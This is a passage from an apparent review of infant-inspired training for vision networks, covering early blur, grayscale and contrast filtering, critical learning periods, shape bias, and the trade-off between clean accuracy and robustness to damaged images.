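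The third row changes the meaning of the removal test. The test has 16 categories, so random guessing would match the shape and the texture 6.25% of the time each, or 12.5% in total. Without its least colorful filters, the staged network matched one or the other in 12.1% of the images. It had almost stopped recognizing anything, rather than switching from shape to texture, and its few matching answers still matched shape more often than texture.

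The deletions show that the staged network depends heavily on its coarse, colorless filters, and the 2025 study confirmed this with ordinary photographs. The deletions don't establish that these filters specifically create a preference for shape, because the later layers had learned to work with a full set of filters, and deleting a fifth of them without further training can disrupt all of those layers. A more specific test would delete different sets of filters that reduce ordinary accuracy by the same amount, then compare the remaining shape bias. Researchers could also copy the colorless filters into a new network, hold them fixed and train the other layers on clear images. If the new network also favored shape, the filters would be a likely cause.

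Staged training also affected the later layers. The researchers showed both networks 3,000 photographs and their grayscale and blurred copies, then measured how closely each unit's activity for the copies matched its activity for the originals. The match tended to be closer in the staged network at every layer, which may help explain why it tolerated the loss of color. However, staged training took more epochs to reach stable accuracy.

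### Separating blur from color

The first phase removed detail and color together, so the experiment can't show which removal raised the shape bias. Blur is the more likely cause, since Jang and Tong substantially raised shape bias by adding strong blur to images that were already grayscale. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network that had acquired a shape bias another way was no more accurate on grayscale photographs than an ordinary network, which is evidence that shape bias and tolerance of missing color are separate. Lu and colleagues examine the effect of color separately in larger models.

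*The Shape of Events* also tested a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. Its accuracy fell from 66% on color photographs to about 50% on grayscale ones. An ordinary network scored roughly 13 points higher on the grayscale photographs. Training a network to tolerate one kind of change can evidently make it worse at tolerating another, so tolerance of missing color has to come from something other than general robustness.

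The choice of network also limits what we can learn from the filter studies. AlexNet's first-layer filters are unusually large, even at their original size. Many later networks either start with much smaller filters, which are too small to hold a coarse pattern, or divide the image into patches. The follow-up on learning rates repeated its main accuracy results with ResNet, a more modern design, but early training may affect different layers in that network.

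The biological account faces other difficulties. In monkeys, closing the eyes temporarily early in life damages magnocellular units in the visual cortex more than parvocellular ones. Vogelsang and colleagues suggest that the monkeys missed the blurred input that the magnocellular pathway needs, but they acknowledge that a critical period specific to that pathway would also explain the damage. The account also fits poorly with evidence from people who had early cataracts. Their sensitivity to rapid change, which the magnocellular pathway specializes in detecting, survives better than their spatial vision. Magnocellular and parvocellular cells also already differ in the retina, and parts of the division may exist before a baby sees anything. The networks show that experience could produce a similar division, but not that it does so in people.

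### Blur in time

In the monkey brain's relay station between the retina and the cortex, magnocellular cells also respond most strongly to changes about twice as fast as those parvocellular cells prefer. To look for a similar link in networks, Vogelsang and colleagues extended AlexNet's filters across several video frames and trained it to recognize 600 kinds of action, using blurred grayscale videos for the first 120 epochs and clear color ones for the next 120. The filters that changed most from frame to frame were also coarse and colorless. The standard network showed a weaker form of the same link, so staged training was not necessary to produce it.

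In those videos, the researchers degraded only detail and color. Newborns also see rapid changes poorly. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), in *Examining the potential functional significance of initially poor temporal acuity*, imitated this by averaging each frame with the frames around it, which smears anything that moves. They used Something-Something V2, a video dataset in which the order of events matters. Networks trained and tested on videos with scrambled frames scored 16.6 percentage points lower than networks that used normal videos. The drop was only 3.4 points on the action videos from the earlier experiment.

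Each first-layer filter covered 11 frames. Training on time-blurred videos produced filters with slow, smooth motion, whether or not the individual frames were blurred too. The filters stayed slow even when the second half of training switched to clear videos. The table gives the share of test videos that each network classified correctly.

| Training | Clear | Blurred in time | Blurred in space | Blurred in both |
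|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear throughout | 28.4% | 11.5% | 24.4% | 8.7% |
| Blurred in time throughout | 17.4% | 25.1% | 14.5% | 21.6% |
| Blurred in time, then clear | 26.5% | 20.6% | 22.5% | 16.4% |
| Blurred in both, then clear | 25.8% | 19.1% | 24.3% | 17.8% |

Starting with time-blurred videos lowered the network's score by 1.9 points on clear videos and raised it by 9.1 points on time-blurred ones. By the same calculation as for blurred faces, the staged network does better overall when more than about 17% of the videos are time-blurred. Unlike Jang and Tong's object network, it kept most of its tolerance for blur after the blur was removed from training. However, the experiment did not include a network trained on a mix of clear and time-blurred videos. With faces, mixed training did better than staged training.

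The slow filters also fit poorly with the proposed origin of the two pathways. If cells that form their preferences early take on the limits of early vision, and early vision is blurred in time, then magnocellular cells should prefer slow changes, but they actually prefer fast ones. The blur in time may be too brief to shape these cells, since sensitivity to rapid change matures sooner than acuity, but then it is also less likely to have the lasting benefit that the video experiment suggests. Researchers could check whether the coarsest filters are also the slowest in the network that began with both kinds of blur. If they are, the training reproduces the magnocellular pathway's preference for coarse patterns but reverses its preference for fast changes.

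## The visual acuity curriculum and the claim that early blur does lasting harm

Early training on degraded images can change a network's filters in ways that later training does not undo, and those changes may hurt its performance. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) found that networks trained first on blurred images remained worse at classifying clear ones. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025), however, reported that networks trained first on blurred images were more robust to damaged images.

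### Blur as a deficit

Kittens that grow up with one eye closed can permanently lose vision in that eye. Biologists usually attribute such critical periods to chemical changes that make the brain less adaptable with age. Achille and colleagues asked whether artificial neural networks, which have no such chemistry, also have critical periods.

They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 32 pixels wide, in 10 categories. At the start of training, they shrank each picture to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again, so it could show at most four light-and-dark cycles across its width. After a number of epochs that varied between runs, they switched to clear pictures and trained for another 160 epochs. Every network therefore trained on clear pictures for the same number of epochs, whether or not it had started with blur.

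If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network did much worse on clear pictures, with up to three times as many errors. The researchers also moved a 40-epoch blurred period to different points in training. It did the most harm around epoch 30, when accuracy would normally be rising fast, and little or none late in training.

Other changes to the training data did less lasting harm than blur. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels soon recovered, while those that began with random noise in place of pictures suffered some lasting harm. The researchers' explanation is that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blur that they contain no fine detail.

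Achille and colleagues' comparison of the blur to a cataract fits children poorly, because healthy newborns have blurry vision and a dense cataract is closer to the noise condition. Blur damaged the networks more than noise did, the reverse of the pattern in children. The researchers say they did not set out to show that networks are valid models of the brain.

### Why early images have a lasting effect

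To explain the critical period, Achille and colleagues measured how much a network depends on each of its weights. If they changed a weight by a small amount δ, the change in the network's predictions grew in proportion to

F · δ²

where F is the weight's Fisher information. A weight with a high F matters a great deal to the output, while the network hardly needs one with an F near zero. Adding up F over all the weights gives a rough measure of how strongly the network's parts are connected.

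This total rose steeply in the early epochs, then fell while accuracy kept improving slowly. The rise and fall closely matched the network's sensitivity to blur. The researchers infer that a network builds its important connections early, to suit the images it is training on at the time, and afterwards mostly prunes them.

The results for individual layers were similar. The network relied most on its middle layers when the pictures were clear, but on its later layers when they were blurred, because blurring removed the small and medium-sized patterns that the middle layers normally process. The middle layers recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted 100 epochs, they stayed underdeveloped, and the first-layer filters stayed smooth even after long training on clear pictures. This is good evidence that the blur changed how the network was organized, but the match between Fisher information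 and sensitivity is a correlation and does not establish the cause.

A simpler model shows how an early disadvantage can become permanent. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks that only multiply and add, with two parallel pathways feeding one output, like two eyes. If the weights along a pathway with D layers all have the same strength q, they grow at a rate proportional to

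q^(D−1) × (error still to be explained)

A pathway with weights twice as strong as another's learns twice as fast in a two-layer network and eight times as fast in a four-layer one. As the stronger pathway learns, it removes the error that both learn from, so the weaker one has little left to learn. When researchers blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned everything, but blocking it for 150 epochs late in training had a negligible effect.

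These networks trained at a constant learning rate, so a critical period does not require a falling one. But blocking a pathway differs from blurring its input, and the model does not predict how much harm a given amount of blur will do.

### Whether the harm is permanent

Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of further training could overcome the deficit from early blur. But their main experiment reduced the learning rate by 3% every epoch, so a network that trained on blurred pictures for 100 epochs started training on clear ones at less than 5% of the original rate. They repeated the experiment at a constant rate and still found a critical period, but that rate was only a fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate.

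Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the harm from early blur, then reset the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended. With the reset, the network performed almost as well as one trained on clear pictures from the start, and higher reset values worked better. Much of the apparently permanent damage therefore came from a learning rate too low to undo what the network had learned during the blur. This agrees with the color experiments, in which cutting the learning rate after the grayscale phase helped preserve colorless filters.

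The severity of the blur matters too. Pawlak had used extreme pixelation to imitate the original deficit. With Gaussian blur instead, at the highest standard setting of a common benchmark, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points even without resetting the learning rate.

With larger pictures and milder filtering, the harm can disappear. In *EfficientTrain++*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, on ImageNet for 300 epochs. Standard training reached 80.3% accuracy. Removing all patterns finer than 60 cycles across the picture for the first 225 epochs gave 80.2%. With a cutoff of 40 cycles, filtering the first 150 epochs gave 80.1%, and filtering the first 225 gave 79.4%. The researchers wanted to reduce the computation needed for training, since pictures without fine detail can be smaller. Even the 40-cycle cutoff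 kept ten times as many cycles as an 8 × 8 picture can hold.

Studies of language also suggest that early training can leave a lasting trace without doing lasting harm. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted from abroad. One network that started with German ended with 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French. Traces of the first language remained in the lowest layers, and networks that had lost a language relearned it 14% faster than networks new to it. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found no critical period in ordinary training of text models until the researchers deliberately made the weights harder to change.

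Early blur can therefore do lasting harm, but the amount of harm depends on three settings that anyone using blur to improve robustness has to choose: how strong the blur is, how long it lasts and the learning rate afterwards.

### How the visual acuity curriculum works

Raj and Gandhi's visual acuity curriculum uses blurred pictures for the first fifth of training. It halves the blur level at each stage and roughly doubles the stage's length, to imitate acuity that improves quickly at first and then more slowly. For CIFAR-10, the schedule is 13 epochs at σ = 2, 27 at σ = 1 and 160 labeled as clear. The strongest blur, σ = 2, is severe for such small pictures, since a pattern of four cycles across the picture keeps only 29% of its contrast.

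When Raj and Gandhi switched to clear pictures, accuracy on blurred ones fell sharply, just as it had in Jang and Tong's object networks. They therefore added replay, which brings back earlier blur levels in later stages. In stage k, the probability of giving a picture the blur level from stage j is

p_j = n_j / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k)

where n is the number of epochs assigned to each stage. In the final stage, for example, the probability of σ = 2 is 13 / (13 + 27 + 160), or 6.5%. The same calculation gives the mixture for the whole run.

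| Epochs | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 14–40 | 32.5% | 67.5% | 0% |
| 41–200 | 6.5% | 13.5% | 80% |
| Whole run | 16% | 20% | 64% |

The curriculum includes blurred pictures throughout training. A fifth of the pictures in the final stage are blurred, and that stage contains about 44% of all the blurred pictures in the run. The curriculum is therefore a blurred start followed by mixed training, rather than staged training that ends on only clear pictures.

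Replay also makes the results harder to interpret, because keeping blurred pictures in the training set makes a model tolerant of blur even if training doesn't start with them. In Raj and Gandhi's tests, blurring a fifth of the pictures throughout training worked nearly as well as the curriculum.

### Clean and corrupted accuracy

Raj and Gandhi tested the curriculum on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. They measured the error on clean test pictures and the unnormalized mean corruption error (mCE) on damaged ones. Each pair of figures in the table shows the error with standard training, then with the curriculum.

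The last column applies the break-even formula from the blurred-face experiment. It gives the share of pictures that would have to be damaged, with the benchmark's mix of damage types and severities, before the curriculum reduced the total number of errors.

| Data and network | Clean error | mCE | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-Conv | 6.13% → 6.77% | 31.19% → 27.83% | 16% |
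| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.24% → 6.92% | 25.03% → 18.78% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 6.55% → 10.37% | 28.67% → 20.37% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | 14.66% → 16.90% | 33.03% → 29.60% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | 7.07% → 7.66% | 17.00% → 16.39% | 49% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 13.12% → 15.24% | 53.66% → 49.23% | 32% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 10.96% → 15.98% | 51.86% → 49.03% | 64% |

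The curriculum reduced mCE but raised clean error for every network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it cut errors on corrupted images by a quarter but increased errors on clean images by nearly a third. Raj and Gandhi call the loss of clean accuracy marginal, which is fair for All-Conv but not for ResNet-50, whose clean error rose by five points while its mCE fell by less than three.

ConvNeXt, the most modern of the designs, was already the most robust on CIFAR-10 and gained only 0.6 points. That gain is too small to rely on because, although the CIFAR-10 figures in the table are averages of three runs, Raj and Gandhi elsewhere report an mCE of 17.58% for ResNet-18 with the same curriculum, 1.2 points below the figure here. The ImageNet-100 results come from single runs, so it is unclear how much chance contributed to them.

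### Which kinds of damage the curriculum helps with

Raj and Gandhi write that there is "no conflict" between their training and the test, because Gaussian blur is not among the test's 15 corruptions. But four of the 15 are other kinds of blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, designed the defocus corruption to represent an out-of-focus image, which Gaussian blur is also commonly used to imitate.

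Mintun (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that altering training pictures helps most when the changes resemble the corruptions in the test. Several popular methods did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to look different from the benchmark's. Blur produces the familiar trade-off even without a developmental schedule. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), mixing more blurred pictures into CIFAR-10 training generally worsened performance on clean pictures, while moderate blur greatly improved performance on blurred ones.

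The improvement is unlikely to come entirely from the blur tests. If they accounted for all of ResNet-18's 6.25-point gain on CIFAR-10, its error on those four tests would have had to fall by an average of 23 points. Raj and Gandhi also report improvements with random noise, snow and frost, none of which appeared in training. A separate average for the other 11 corruptions would show how much the training helps with unfamiliar ones.

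The curriculum made networks worse at handling changes in brightness and contrast. Raj and Gandhi suggest that early blur removes the sparse detail in dark pictures, and that people adapt to dim light through a mechanism the curriculum does not imitate. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers a more general explanation. Noise mostly disturbs fine patterns, while fog and reduced contrast mostly disturb broad ones. A network that has learned to rely on broad patterns should therefore cope better with noise and worse with fog or low contrast.

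Yin and colleagues tested this by placing a filter that removed fine detail in front of a network. Accuracy improved on noisy and blurred pictures but fell on foggy and low-contrast ones. On this account, relying on broad patterns both helps the curriculum with noise and hurts it with contrast. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) likewise found that even mild fog can make networks fail when they use broad patterns as a shortcut.

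The account has exceptions. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise made to match fog's mixture of broad and fine patterns, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), training on coarse pictures before detailed ones made a network better at handling fog and changes in brightness and contrast, but more sensitive to fine-grained damage, the reverse of Raj and Gandhi's pattern. The paper attributes this to the detailed pictures late in training. Replay may prevent that shift by keeping some blurred pictures until the end, but Raj and Gandhi's experiment differs from this one in too many other ways to be sure.

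### Combining the curriculum with other augmentations

Engineers already make networks more robust by altering training pictures at random. RandAugment applies randomly chosen edits, such as rotation and shearing, while AutoAugment uses combinations that an automated search found to work well. Raj and Gandhi added their curriculum to both, blurring each picture before the other edits. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 follow.

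| Training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 4.97% | 18.77% |
| RandAugment and curriculum | 6.08% | 14.59% |
| AutoAugment | 4.78% | 18.21% |
| AutoAugment and curriculum | 6.07% | 15.04% |

RandAugment alone was about as robust as the curriculum alone and did not raise clean error, so there is little reason to prefer the curriculum if using only one. Combining them was clearly more robust than using either alone, so the curriculum adds something that RandAugment lacks. That could be practice with blur alone, because Raj and Gandhi did not test RandAugment with ordinary blurred pictures mixed in from the start. The benefit also varied by method. With MixUp, which blends pairs of pictures, the curriculum reduced mCE only from 19.00% to 18.66%. Raj and Gandhi also report some added protection against adversarial attacks, though not with every method.

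### How both findings can be right

Raj and Gandhi present their results as a challenge to the idea that networks have a critical period, but they accept that one exists for clean accuracy, which is all that Achille and colleagues measured. In Raj and Gandhi's own experiments, longer or stronger blur also raised clean error. When they lengthened the blurred phase from 5% to 40% of training, mCE fell from 19% to 17.3%, but clean error rose to 9.02%. On ImageNet-100, raising the starting blur from σ = 4 to 8 and then 16 increased ResNet-18's clean error from 14.18% to 15.24% and then 17.48%. The standard curriculum on CIFAR-10 blurs images for 40 epochs, which is about when Achille and colleagues found that severe damage begins.

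The loss on clean pictures and the gain on damaged ones may have the same cause. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into two versions, one with only the coarse patterns and one with only fine detail that people can barely see. For some pictures, a network classified the fine-detail version correctly but misclassified the coarse version, which looked almost identical to the original. Such detail helps a network classify clean pictures, but noise or blur easily destroys it. A network with smooth filters relies less on this detail, so it is less accurate on clean pictures but loses less accuracy when the detail is destroyed.

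Early training can produce a similar trade-off without any blur. In *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu and Gurevych (2024) began by training only the last layers of a network, then gradually let the earlier ones learn. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on damaged pictures by up to 3.25 points, but waiting too long to train the earlier layers sharply reduced accuracy on clean pictures. A short delay can therefore improve accuracy on damaged pictures without a large loss of accuracy on clean ones.

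Some of the curriculum's clean error may simply come from less training on clear pictures. Over 200 epochs with replay, the network sees only 128 epochs' worth of clear pictures, compared with 200 in standard training. Achille and colleagues gave all their networks the same number of clear pictures, so a difference in that number cannot explain the harm they found. Raj and Gandhi could test this explanation by extending the final stage until their network had seen as many clear pictures as the standard one.

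Neither experiment shows whether the benefit of early blur lasts after the blur is removed. Achille and colleagues removed it completely but did not test their networks on damaged pictures, while Raj and Gandhi tested on damaged pictures but kept some blur in their main curriculum until the end. Researchers could use Pawlak's reset of the learning rate to find out. They could train a network on blurred pictures, switch entirely to clear ones at the full learning rate, and track its error on both clear and damaged pictures. If accuracy on clear pictures recovered but the network became fragile again, the harm and the benefit would be two effects of the same filters. If accuracy recovered and the network stayed robust, early blur would have a lasting benefit without lasting harm.

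## The developmental visual diet: acuity, contrast and color together

Most experiments with infant-inspired training have changed only the blur, in one or a few steps, though some have also switched from grayscale to color. Lu and colleagues, at Osnabrück University and the Freie Universität Berlin, built a training schedule called the developmental visual diet, which follows how acuity, contrast sensitivity and color vision each develop at their own rate from birth to age 25.

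Networks trained on this schedule relied on shape almost as much as people do, and they handled damaged pictures much better than conventionally trained networks. When the researchers trained networks on each part of the schedule separately, contrast had a much larger effect than blur.

### From eye tests to image filters

The researchers collected published measurements of human vision, citing 15 sources for acuity, seven for contrast sensitivity and four for color, and fitted a smooth curve to each set. At each epoch, the training program calculates the network's simulated age, reads the three values for that age off the curves and filters every picture to match. Only the pictures change with age, not the network's structure, and the tests don't use the age filters.

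For acuity, the program blurs the picture. The blur level is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is acuity written as a fraction, such as 20/100. The formula scales up the 2018 face experiment, which used σ = 4 on pictures 100 pixels wide to imitate 20/600. For a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9.0 at 20/600, 1.5 at 20/100 and 0.3 at 20/20. The last value leaves the picture almost unchanged.

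For contrast, the program first splits the picture into striped patterns of every width and orientation, which reproduce the picture exactly when added together. Each pattern has a power, the square of its amplitude. The program deletes every pattern whose power falls below a threshold T, then adds the rest back together. At an age of t months,

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age as a share of the adult value. The researchers choose β and λ. β sets the threshold at birth, when C is close to 0. With β = 0.0001, the program then deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power, or a hundredth of its amplitude. The threshold falls as C rises and reaches zero when C reaches 1. λ is the age in months after which the threshold can fall faster than C alone would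 make it.

For color, the program blends a grayscale copy of the picture with the original:

filtered picture = (1 − S) · grayscale + S · color

S rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. A strongly red pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 50 and 50 has a gray value of 95. At S = 0.25, it becomes a faintly reddish gray with values of 121, 84 and 84.

### How the three versions differ

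The researchers also had to choose how fast the network ages, a setting they call α. They tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 months of development per epoch, along with four values of β and three of λ, for a total of 48 combinations. To save computing time, they ran this search on mini-ecoset, a set of 280,000 pictures in 112 categories. Combinations that raised shape bias tended to lower accuracy, so they kept three: S, which favors shape; P, which favors recognition performance; and B, which balances the two. They then used these settings on the full ecoset collection without further tuning.

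| Training | Months per epoch (α) | Threshold at birth (β) | λ (months) | Shape bias, mini-ecoset | Shape bias, ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | – | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| P | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| S | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

P has the harshest start, with a threshold at birth four times as high as in the other two, but its lower λ brings the threshold down sooner. By a simulated age of twelve and a half, P's threshold is only a third higher than B's, and P reaches that age in epoch 38, compared with epoch 75 for B.

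All the networks trained for 300 epochs. At these rates, S reaches age 25 only at the end, B after 150 epochs and P after 75, so B and P should have spent the rest of their training on almost unfiltered pictures. If so, their preference for shape survived a long period of clear images, unlike the tolerance of blur in Jang and Tong's object networks. S does not test whether the preference survives such a period, because some contrast filtering continues for nearly the whole run.

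### Shape bias and accuracy

On ecoset, the standard ResNet-50 classified 62.99% of ordinary pictures correctly. P reached 65.03% and doubled the shape bias, while B lost 4.3 points. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so P's small gain in accuracy needs repeating. The gain is still notable because Raj and Gandhi's visual acuity curriculum raised the error on clean pictures for every network they tried. S's shape bias of 0.90 falls within the human range.

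The search picked settings by their scores on the shape-bias test, which could have inflated those scores. The scores changed little when the researchers switched the training images to ecoset, and S also came close to the human level on ImageNet. B's settings also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including two vision transformers, so the effect is not limited to one training set or one kind of network. However, the test images were the same each time. The other tests played no part in choosing the settings, so they are better evidence that the networks use shape.

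A network can also have a high shape bias only because it has stopped giving texture answers. That does not seem to fully explain B's result, since the share of conflicting images it classified by shape rose during training. The researchers' heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to each answer also show that B relied on regions spread over the object's shape, while the standard network relied on small patches or on scattered parts of the background. However, the overall scores are medians across 16 categories, so a few categories in which a network still goes by texture have little effect on them.

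B had a strong shape bias by a simulated age of about 20 months. Lu and colleagues compare this with toddlers, who prefer shape by around age two. But simulated age depends on how many months each epoch represents. B reaches 20 months after ten epochs, when S is at 10 months and P is at 40. The match with toddlers would mean more if all three versions acquired their shape bias at the same simulated age instead of after the same amount of training.

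### Shapes hidden in scenes

IllusionBench tests shape recognition with pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a market, whose contents form the outline of something else, such as a cat or a teapot. People see the hidden shape easily. The benchmark has 6,874 pictures that combine 16 shapes with 11 scenes. Each model had to assign each picture to one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the researchers checked whether that category matched the hidden shape or the scene.

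| Model | Answers that matched the hidden shape |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8.71% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.47% |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures | 14.32% |
| GPT-4o | 15.17% |
| ResNet-50, P | 16.43% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 17.13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.24% |
| ResNet-50, S | 36.21% |

S found the hidden shape four times as often as the standard network. It named the scene in 20.07% of pictures, compared with about 60% for other models. In the remaining 44%, its answer matched neither the shape nor the scene, so S still failed to identify most of the shapes. P, which keeps its accuracy on ordinary pictures, did slightly worse than the large vision transformer and clearly worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash. The record score therefore belongs to S, the version tuned for shape, and an engineer who needs high accuracy on ordinary photographs would not get it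 from P.

Restyling replaces an object's natural texture with another, such as that of a painting, so texture no longer predicts the category. Training on restyled pictures gave a network a high shape bias, but it still found few hidden shapes, which shows why a second test of shape was necessary. When the researchers mapped the networks' internal activity, this network still grouped the pictures mainly by scene, while the networks trained on the developmental diet grouped them by shape. Ignoring texture is evidently not enough to make a network combine separate parts of a scene into one outline.

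The comparison with multimodal models, which process both text and images, is less informative. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted these models to spot the shape. But in the prompt given in their methods section, they only ask for the best of the 1,000 ImageNet labels and do not mention a hidden shape. A model that detects both a forest and a cat could reasonably name the forest. Asking each model what shape the scene forms would better test whether it can recognize the shape.

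GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. More recent reports suggest that the general weakness persists. ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) describes a study in which more than 200 models often failed on simple silhouettes, such as the outline of a cat, that people recognize reliably. According to Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle*, AI sometimes mistakes altered pictures for crossword puzzles, while people recognize cats and cars even in fog or half hidden. Indiana University found that even toddlers recognize silhouettes better than isolated patches of detail. But silhouettes appear alone on a plain background, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it would do on IllusionBench.

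### Results on damaged pictures

The researchers compared B with the standard network on 16 kinds of image damage, four each of noise, blur, weather and poor image quality, at five severities. At high severities, B was about twice as accurate on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on poor image quality, such as heavy compression or missing pixels. Such ratios can make a gain look large when the baseline is very low, since going from 5% to 10% also doubles accuracy. Averaging over three training runs makes these results more dependable than most of the shape-bias figures. All three versions beat the standard network on every kind of damage, and S was usually the best.

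B's accuracy also stayed close to that of Jang and Tong's participants as faces and objects became more blurred. Jang and Tong's own staged network achieved this with faces but not with objects. One reason for the difference may be that Lu and colleagues applied random augmentations, including Gaussian blur, to all their networks throughout training, so B still trained on some blurred pictures after its simulated acuity had matured. This can't be enough on its own, because the standard network was trained with the same random blur and still failed quickly, but it may have helped B keep what it had learned earlier. Lu and colleagues also trained a version without the random blur and found a similar shape bias. Testing that version on blurred objects would show whether it also tolerates blur.

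None of the 16 damage tests changed brightness or contrast or added fog, the conditions in which blur training has done worst. The weather tests were rain, drizzle, snow and an icy window. Fog weakens nearly every pattern in a picture at once, which could be a particular problem for a network that learned from pictures containing only strong patterns. But practice with missing contrast information might help. Tests of brightness, contrast and fog are the most useful ones to add, because contrast is what distinguishes this diet from earlier ones.

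### Why contrast had more effect than blur

To find out which filters mattered, the researchers trained a network on every combination of the three, using B's settings.

| Filters during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and color | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Acuity, contrast and color | 0.85 |

Contrast alone produced about three-quarters of the full increase, and acuity alone about a seventh. The pattern was similar with damaged pictures, where all three filters together worked best. Contrast helped with most kinds of damage, while acuity and color helped mainly with motion blur, defocus and file compression, and helped little with noise or bad weather.

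Lu and colleagues explain this by noting that coarse patterns do not always carry information about shape. Blurring a picture of an elephant removes the wrinkles in its skin but keeps every broad pattern, strong or faint. The strong ones, such as the difference between a dark body and a bright sky, describe the overall structure, while the faint ones add little beyond uneven patches of texture. A contrast filter removes the faint patterns at every scale, so the network has to learn from the strong ones. In their example pictures, the strong coarse patterns show recognizable objects and the faint ones do not.

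If they are right, the research that began with the 2018 face experiment concentrated on blur, the less important limit of infant vision. The failures of blur-to-clear training with objects would then count against blur, not against the wider idea that poor early vision is useful. But a contrast filter does not seem essential in every kind of training, because the networks in *Learning to See Through a Baby’s Eyes* became more robust without one, on a diet of color, acuity and continuous motion.

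The experiment also does not compare blur and contrast on equal terms, because heavy blur ends very early in this schedule. By Maurer's figures, infants reach 20/100 at about six months. B passes that age after three epochs, and σ is below 1.5 from then on. Contrast sensitivity matures much more slowly, so the contrast filter stays active for far longer. Lu and colleagues suggest that this slow development may be why contrast has a deeper effect. Jang and Tong's results also suggest that duration matters. With heavy blur throughout training and no contrast filter, their networks reached a shape bias above 60% and improved on random noise, where the brief blur in this experiment hardly helped.

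The contrast filter also removes fine detail. Fine patterns in photographs usually have much less power than coarse ones, so they fall below the threshold first. For example, if a pattern with one cycle across the picture has a hundredth of the maximum power, and power falls with the square of the number of cycles, a threshold of one ten-thousandth deletes everything finer than ten cycles. A newborn's blur also removes nearly all detail beyond roughly that point. "Contrast alone" may therefore include a good deal of blur, and this blur lasts for years of simulated age instead of months.

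The search also tuned the strength of the contrast filter through β and λ, while the acuity formula has no such settings. The number of months per epoch affects how long the blur lasts, but the researchers chose it for all three filters together. A fairer experiment would stretch the blur over as many epochs as the contrast filter and match the two filters by how much of each picture's power they remove. If contrast still produced the higher shape bias, the explanation based on faint patterns would be much stronger. Each combination in the existing experiment also had only one training run. The difference between 0.73 and 0.41 is unlikely to be chance, but the three-point difference between acuity alone and acuity with color could be.

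### How closely the schedule follows human development

The contrast filter only crudely imitates an infant's eye. It deletes patterns just below the threshold and keeps those just above it at full strength, and this sudden cutoff can leave visible artifacts in the picture. It also uses a single sensitivity value at each age for all stripe widths. Lu and colleagues tried several more realistic filters. One used a gradual cutoff, another used a separate sensitivity for each stripe width, and a third weakened patterns instead of deleting them. All gave similar results in single runs, so the effect does not depend on the details of the cutoff. The researchers still call their filter an approximation, partly because infant experiments disagree about absolute contrast thresholds and may measure attention or motivation as well as vision.

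The program also applies every limit to the picture, although the curves come from people's behavior in vision tests, which depends on the brain as well as the eye. *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks* (Mohapatra, 2026) used filters based on measurements from the first two years of life and fed the filtered input to small networks that learned over a simulated first year. At the newborn stage, decoding a toy's position from the network's activity scored 0.00, where 1 is perfect, while a network trained directly on the same filtered input scored 0.57. The filtered pictures therefore contained information that the newborn-stage network did not extract. People who look at a filtered photograph may overestimate how much a newborn can make of it.

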